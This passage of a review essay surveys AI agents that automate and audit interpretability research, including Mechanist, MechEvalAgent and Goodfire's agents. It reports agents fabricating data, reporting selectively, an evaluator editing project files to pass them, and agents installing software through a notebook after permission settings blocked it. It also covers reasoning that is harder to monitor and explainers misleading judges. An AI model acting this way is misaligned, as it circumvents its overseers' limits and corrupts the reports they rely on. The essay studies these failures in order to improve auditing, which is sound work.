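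In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found multiple circuits for IOI in GPT-2. Their algorithm searches for a small set of connections that can do the task with everything else set to zero, then searches again with a penalty for reusing connections. The first two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

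It is less clear that the intact network uses all these circuits. Removing the first one leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which would not happen if the two mechanisms were independent. The researchers also found a circuit with three connections that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7 and then to the output. In the published account, head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In the three-connection version, it receives the content of the tokens but no signal about where to attend. If it attends to all tokens equally as a result, it will suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, which is enough to favour "Mary". That would be a shortcut created by switching off the rest of the network, not an alternative account of how GPT-2 normally does the task.

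Circuits with different structures can also compute the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The tests can detect real differences, since they found one in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

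The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may come partly from differences in methods and tasks. One group penalised overlap and zeroed everything outside the circuit, while the other generally did neither and relied on patching.

The most recent evidence concerns individual neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. He wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models, chose 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets. For each subset, he replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step ("Simba" in the riddle).

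For the *Lion King* question, four of the 12 neurons were enough to reverse Qwen3-1.7B's preference. Across the three models, the full set reversed the preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. Such pairs of subsets were found in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

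The choice of circuit matters less for an agent like Haklay and colleagues' than these studies might suggest, because the evaluators tell it which components to explain. The finding that multiple interpretations can fit a single circuit is more relevant. If two descriptions of a head fit all the available evidence, comparing the agent's description with the published one doesn't prove the agent right or wrong.

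Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it allows people to predict or control the network. Evaluators could test for this by giving a reader the agent's description of a head and asking them to predict the result of a new patching experiment. This would also check the description's wording, which the swap measure ignores. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a test of this kind on explanations of behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected responses from language models and edits the prompts to see what causes them. Agents then predicted the results of the edits. Those with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than those that had only read the transcript.

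## Automating a whole study and auditing its record

Most of the agents described so far start from something people picked for them, such as a feature, a head or a circuit. Some newer systems also choose the question, the data and the methods, and then write up the result. These systems can make a mistake at any of these stages, and a reader who sees only the final report may have no way to notice it.

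### How Mechanist runs a study

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A person gives it a topic, such as improving the safety of language models through interpretability, and four agents then work in turn. In the paper's case studies, all four agents were built on Claude Opus 4.7.

The hypothesis agent searches two knowledge graphs, which are databases that link papers to related papers, methods and findings. One covers about 13,000 studies of how AI models work, and the other covers 43 million papers from 26 fields. The experiment agent turns a hypothesis into code, using a library of 32 methods that includes ablation, activation patching and SAEs. For each method, the library describes how to use it, how it commonly fails and how it can be adjusted. The agent runs a small trial before the full experiment.

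The verification agent checks the data and metrics and traces each reported result to a completed experiment. If the evidence supports a conclusion, the agent tests whether it still holds with other methods, datasets or models. If it doesn't, the iteration agent combines this feedback with a review by GPT-5.4 and sends the study back to the hypothesis or experiment stage. The process ends when the results hold up or the budget for revisions runs out. The agents communicate through saved files rather than a shared conversation, which leaves a record that others can inspect.

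Removing the smaller knowledge graph made the hypotheses less varied. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated Mechanist's hypotheses above those from Claude Code and from AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating research. Neither result shows that the hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which expert reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up study, highly rated ideas did not hold up when researchers carried them out.

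### Unsafe habits from safe answers

Mechanist's first case study is about subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether this also happens when the training data seem to show the opposite trait.

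It trained a teacher to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a student on those. The student then answered 133 multiple-choice questions with pictures, such as how to handle a chemical with a flammability symbol. In a second experiment, an image model that preferred bananas drew fruit, a filter removed every banana, and a student learned from the resulting pictures.

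| Student | Unsafe answers | Bananas drawn as favourite fruit |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| Trained on a regular teacher's output | 18.3% | 2.1% |
| Trained on the altered teacher's output | 48.6% | 25.6% |

The middle row shows that further training alone did not make the student less safe. The 30-point difference between the last two rows is much larger than the sampling error of about four points for 133 questions.

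### Heads for belief

In the second study, Mechanist told a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. It then asked either where the final really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. To find the attention heads involved, it estimated how sensitive the right answer was to each of the model's parameters:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,g)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial s(g \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

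Here $s(g \mid x)$ is the log-probability of the right answer $g$ to prompt $x$, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\theta_i$ is one parameter. Mechanist combined these scores for each head, then removed the highest-ranked heads. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B.

| Heads removed | Questions about reality | Questions about the belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Layer 4, head 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
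| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

To meet the paper's criteria for success, removing the heads must lower accuracy on the target question by at least 0.30, and by clearly more than removing random heads does. It can lower accuracy on the other questions by at most 0.10, and must barely change the model's predictions on ordinary text. Both sets of heads met these criteria. Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate heads for the two kinds of question.

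The three heads may, however, simply suppress an answer that has just appeared in the text, without representing anyone's beliefs. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 0.50. Without these heads, the model usually chose Los Angeles, or its equivalent, whichever question it got. Removing random heads can't distinguish this explanation from one based on beliefs. A better test would be a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone, such as one saying that James once lived there.

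Mechanist next used the heads to improve the models. A small classifier identified the type of question, and the system amplified the matching heads. On new facts, this raised net accuracy by 15.3 percentage points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt gained at most 3.1 points. But the largest gain was in the smallest model, for which the appendix reports "no clean localization". Amplifying heads evidently helped that model, but the gain is weak support for the theory about what the heads do.

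In the last study, people asked Mechanist to make Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, produce proteins with more alpha helices, a type of spiral structure. Mechanist found a suitable feature in an existing SAE and amplified it. Across 900 sequences, the average helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature left it at 43.2%. These percentages come from software predictions of the proteins' structure, not laboratory measurements.

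### What people checked

Wang and colleagues report that three human annotators examined 100 records from the smaller knowledge graph and found over 90% of them accurate. Three experts also scored attempts by Mechanist, Claude Code and AI Scientist to reproduce 16 interpretability papers. For each paper, the systems received only the claim to test.

Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points ahead of Claude Code and 31 to 38 points ahead of AI Scientist. In one case, Claude Code replaced the required steering method with another. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and misplaced files.

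These checks concern Mechanist's general reliability, and the paper does not describe anyone independently repeating the four case studies. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and success criteria as a safeguard.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. The main text gives the unsafe teacher as Qwen3.5-9B, but the appendix gives it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the standard version of subliminal learning, teacher and student start from the same base model, so if they did not here, the result would need a different explanation. The appendix also says in one place that the student's training prompts came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and in another that Mechanist generated them independently. These may only be writing errors, and checking the training logs would settle the matter.

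### Auditing a study by running its code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that audits interpretability studies by rerunning them. Tan, a co-author, described this reviewing agent in 2025. MechEvalAgent reads the plan, code, data and report. A new session of the same model repeats the experiments without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the results.

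The researchers tested it on 30 projects. In ten, an agent tried to replicate a known result. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were projects that people had published. The table shows four things an auditor can check, with examples from these projects.

| Question | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Run it in a fresh environment | One published notebook was not a valid file |
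| Do the numbers come from the experiment described? | Repeat the experiment and compare | A reported correlation of 0.66 used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72 |
| Could the design have refuted the claim? | Look for a control that could have gone the other way | Removing an "important" circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts |
| Does the result hold elsewhere? | Try new data, methods or models | Some checks tested only whether early layers played a similar role in another model, which the human experts considered too shallow |

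The agent in the third study did run a suitable control, but it ignored the result in its report. Another agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. Bai and colleagues suspect that this agent remembered the published conclusion.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the results supported the conclusions. A project could fail a check even if its findings were correct. A block of code that crashed counted as a failure even if the agent fixed the problem in the next block. MechEvalAgent also ran three times on each project, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any one run. A check that wrongly failed 10% of the time would fail at least once in three runs 27% of the time. Under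 majority voting, MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts 89.4% of the time.

None of the agents' own 20 projects gave adequate error bars or statistical tests for their main results, whereas six of the ten human projects did.

The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. If all 51 are real, and people and agent searched independently, a standard formula from wildlife surveys estimates the total:

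$$N \approx \frac{87 \times 118}{67} \approx 153$$

The agent found 118 problems, and people and the agent together found 138, so about 15 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because people and agents are likely to overlook some of the same problems.

The evaluator agreed with the experts much less often when it couldn't run code, only about 45% of the time, mostly because it failed too many projects. The full version usually took less than 30 minutes to evaluate an agent's project and about an hour to evaluate a human's, while the experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project.

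People still caught problems that the evaluator missed. In one study, they noticed that an average supposedly covering several tasks came from a single translation task. In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access. It still tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid failing a project after that.

The evidence for MechEvalAgent's accuracy is limited. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. They rated the agent's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but only after reading its reasons. Tan has warned that researchers lack tools for evaluating automated evaluators. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) distinguishes reviews that help the author from reviews that detect a known error. Researchers could test how well an evaluator detects errors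 by planting some in sound projects and counting how many it finds.

### Code release and sound design

Rerunning code shows whether a result is repeatable, but a badly designed experiment can give the same misleading result every time. Ding and colleagues examined the disclosures for 24 research systems. Code was available for 83%, but the random seeds or execution traces that help others reproduce a run were available for only 38%. The disclosures for two-thirds of the systems explained how the reported result was selected. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code works.

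Ding and colleagues found that automated research systems rarely check whether an experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. For example, an agent may change the method, dataset and settings together, then credit the improvement to the method. It may report one random seed as if it were typical, or try many tests and report only the one that worked. The released code may contain only that test. They recommend naming the main comparison in advance, calculating how much data it needs, and disclosing every test.

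According to the survey, language-model judges did little better than chance when they read a run's record to find the decision that caused a result. Repeating the run with one step changed worked much better. Interpretability is well suited to such tests because the network under study is usually available and responds to an intervention within seconds or minutes, whereas in many other sciences an agent would have to wait for a laboratory.

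In *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents often designed sensible comparisons between candidate features but misread the results, so an auditor should check the raw measurements as well as the agent's description of them. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts.

### Lessons from laboratories

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using agents for interpretability research. The company's main advice is to let agents work in notebooks, which keep code, results and explanations together in one file. Agents that wrote separate scripts tended to leave many near-identical versions with confusing names. Goodfire gives each notebook a date and a descriptive title so that people can find the experiment later.

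Its agent, Scribe, could be impressive. Given Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, Scribe found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported. But the company's agents tended to be too optimistic, in three ways:

- **Shortcuts:** an agent that can't download a dataset may invent data and plot the trend it expects.
- **Selective reporting:** an agent may highlight the one input in a hundred that worked, or describe an $F_1$ score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal.
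- **False breakthroughs:** an agent may accept 100% accuracy at face value when a bug is the cause.

Goodfire uses critic agents to look for these problems during or after the experiment. A critic from another company can help. GPT-5, for example, spotted an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The record also has to cover every tool. When permission settings stopped some agents from installing software through the command line, they installed it through the notebook instead.

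Agents can produce results faster than people can check them, and Goodfire describes human validation as the main bottleneck. Keeping a complete record doesn't remove this bottleneck. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports on a long automated study of attention. The platform saved prompts, messages and tool calls, so people could reconstruct why the agent had abandoned some approaches, but the amount of material made the work hard to follow. The agent repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it. It also withdrew a new mathematical bound because a stronger one already existed, which a formal proof would not reveal because it only confirms that the bound is correct.

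Large laboratories also use agents in this area. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 note on agents that audit a model's alignment, partly with interpretability tools. No large laboratory seems to have published figures on how reliably such agents carry out a whole interpretability study.

Recent models may make agents' records harder to audit. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent built on such a model may drop an experiment without recording why. The log will still contain its commands and their outputs, so auditors should give these more weight than the agent's account of its reasons.

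### When explainer and judge share errors

A language model often judges the explanations that another copy of the same model wrote. If both copies have the same mistaken belief, the judge will accept the error. Suppose that a share $e$ of explanations is wrong, and that the judge accepts wrong explanations with probability $m$ and right ones with probability $a$. The share of accepted explanations that is wrong is

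$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{em}{em + (1-e)a}$$

If 20% of explanations are wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones, 2.7% of the accepted explanations are wrong. If the judge shares the explainer's mistake in half of the wrong cases and always accepts those, but still accepts 10% of the other wrong ones, then $m$, the fraction of wrong explanations it accepts, rises to 0.55, and 13% of the accepted explanations are wrong.

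Adding more copies of the judge doesn't solve this. If three copies must all accept an explanation, and the only mistakes all three make are the ones built into every copy, about 15% of the accepted explanations will be wrong. The extra copies reject some correct explanations by chance but catch none of the shared mistakes. An explainer might also mislead its judge on purpose.

Judges from different companies are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they are not fully independent because their training text overlaps heavily. In Mechanist's reproduction test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the three systems in the same order as the human experts, but Claude Opus 5 rated the systems closer together than the experts did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts were more sensitive to subtle methodological errors.

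Predictions made in advance leave less to the judge's opinion. Before removing the three heads in Pythia-1B, an agent could save a dated file that predicts what will happen if the heads track beliefs and what will happen if they only suppress repeated answers. A simple program could then compare the result with the predictions. The auditor would still have to check that the agent followed the plan. Bai and colleagues found that the plan was not followed in 23% of the projects they examined.

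The claim that Mechanist's student learned only from safe answers depends on GPT-4o's filter, which people could check independently by reading a sample of the answers. If experts read 300 randomly chosen answers and found none unsafe, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the answers were unsafe. That could still be about 24 of the 2,380 answers reported in the main description of the dataset. The experts would then have to decide whether so few could explain the student's behaviour, perhaps by adding 24 unsafe answers to a regular teacher's data and training another student on it.

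### From explanation to correction

The strongest test of an explanation may be whether someone can use it to fix the model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford bases a research agenda on this idea in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), which proposes a system that would let doctors and other experts question a model and correct it in ordinary language. The full system does not exist yet.

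In one example, a doctor asks why a model advised against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. An agent proposes that the model relied on either the patient's age or a broader idea of medical risk. It finds the components involved and tests them on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. It then explains the result in medical terms. If the doctor objects to the weight given to age, the agent compares several ways of changing the model, applies the best one permanently and checks the outcome.

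Barez divides this process into eight research questions, from forming hypotheses to making sure corrections last. Researchers would plant biases, false facts or hidden triggers in a model so that they know which errors are there. They would measure whether experts find more of these errors with the system's explanations than without, and how often the explanations make experts doubt a correct answer. They would also check whether each correction works on new cases and what else it changes. For instance, a model that no longer uses a patient's age might start using the date of birth.

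Barez treats the outcome of a correction as ground truth for the explanation behind it, but a correction can work even if the explanation is wrong. Retraining a model on enough examples might remove its reliance on age even if the agent had found the wrong components. A successful correction is better evidence for the explanation if changing other components by the same amount has no such effect.

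One of the proposed checks is also vulnerable to shared errors. The system includes an investigator, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To stop a medical model from using hair colour, the system would adjust the model's weights until the investigator reported that hair colour had no influence. It would then ask the same investigator whether the correction had worked. The medical model could pass this check while still using hair colour in a way the investigator can't detect. Comparing the medical model's outputs on two patient records that differ only in hair colour would be a more independent test. Barez also plans to test the corrected behaviour directly.

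Permanent corrections also depend on the expert being right. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agenda treats that suggestion as an overreaction and jet lag as more likely. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung. If the system permanently steered the model towards diagnosing jet lag, it could pass every check the expert asked for and still endanger later patients.
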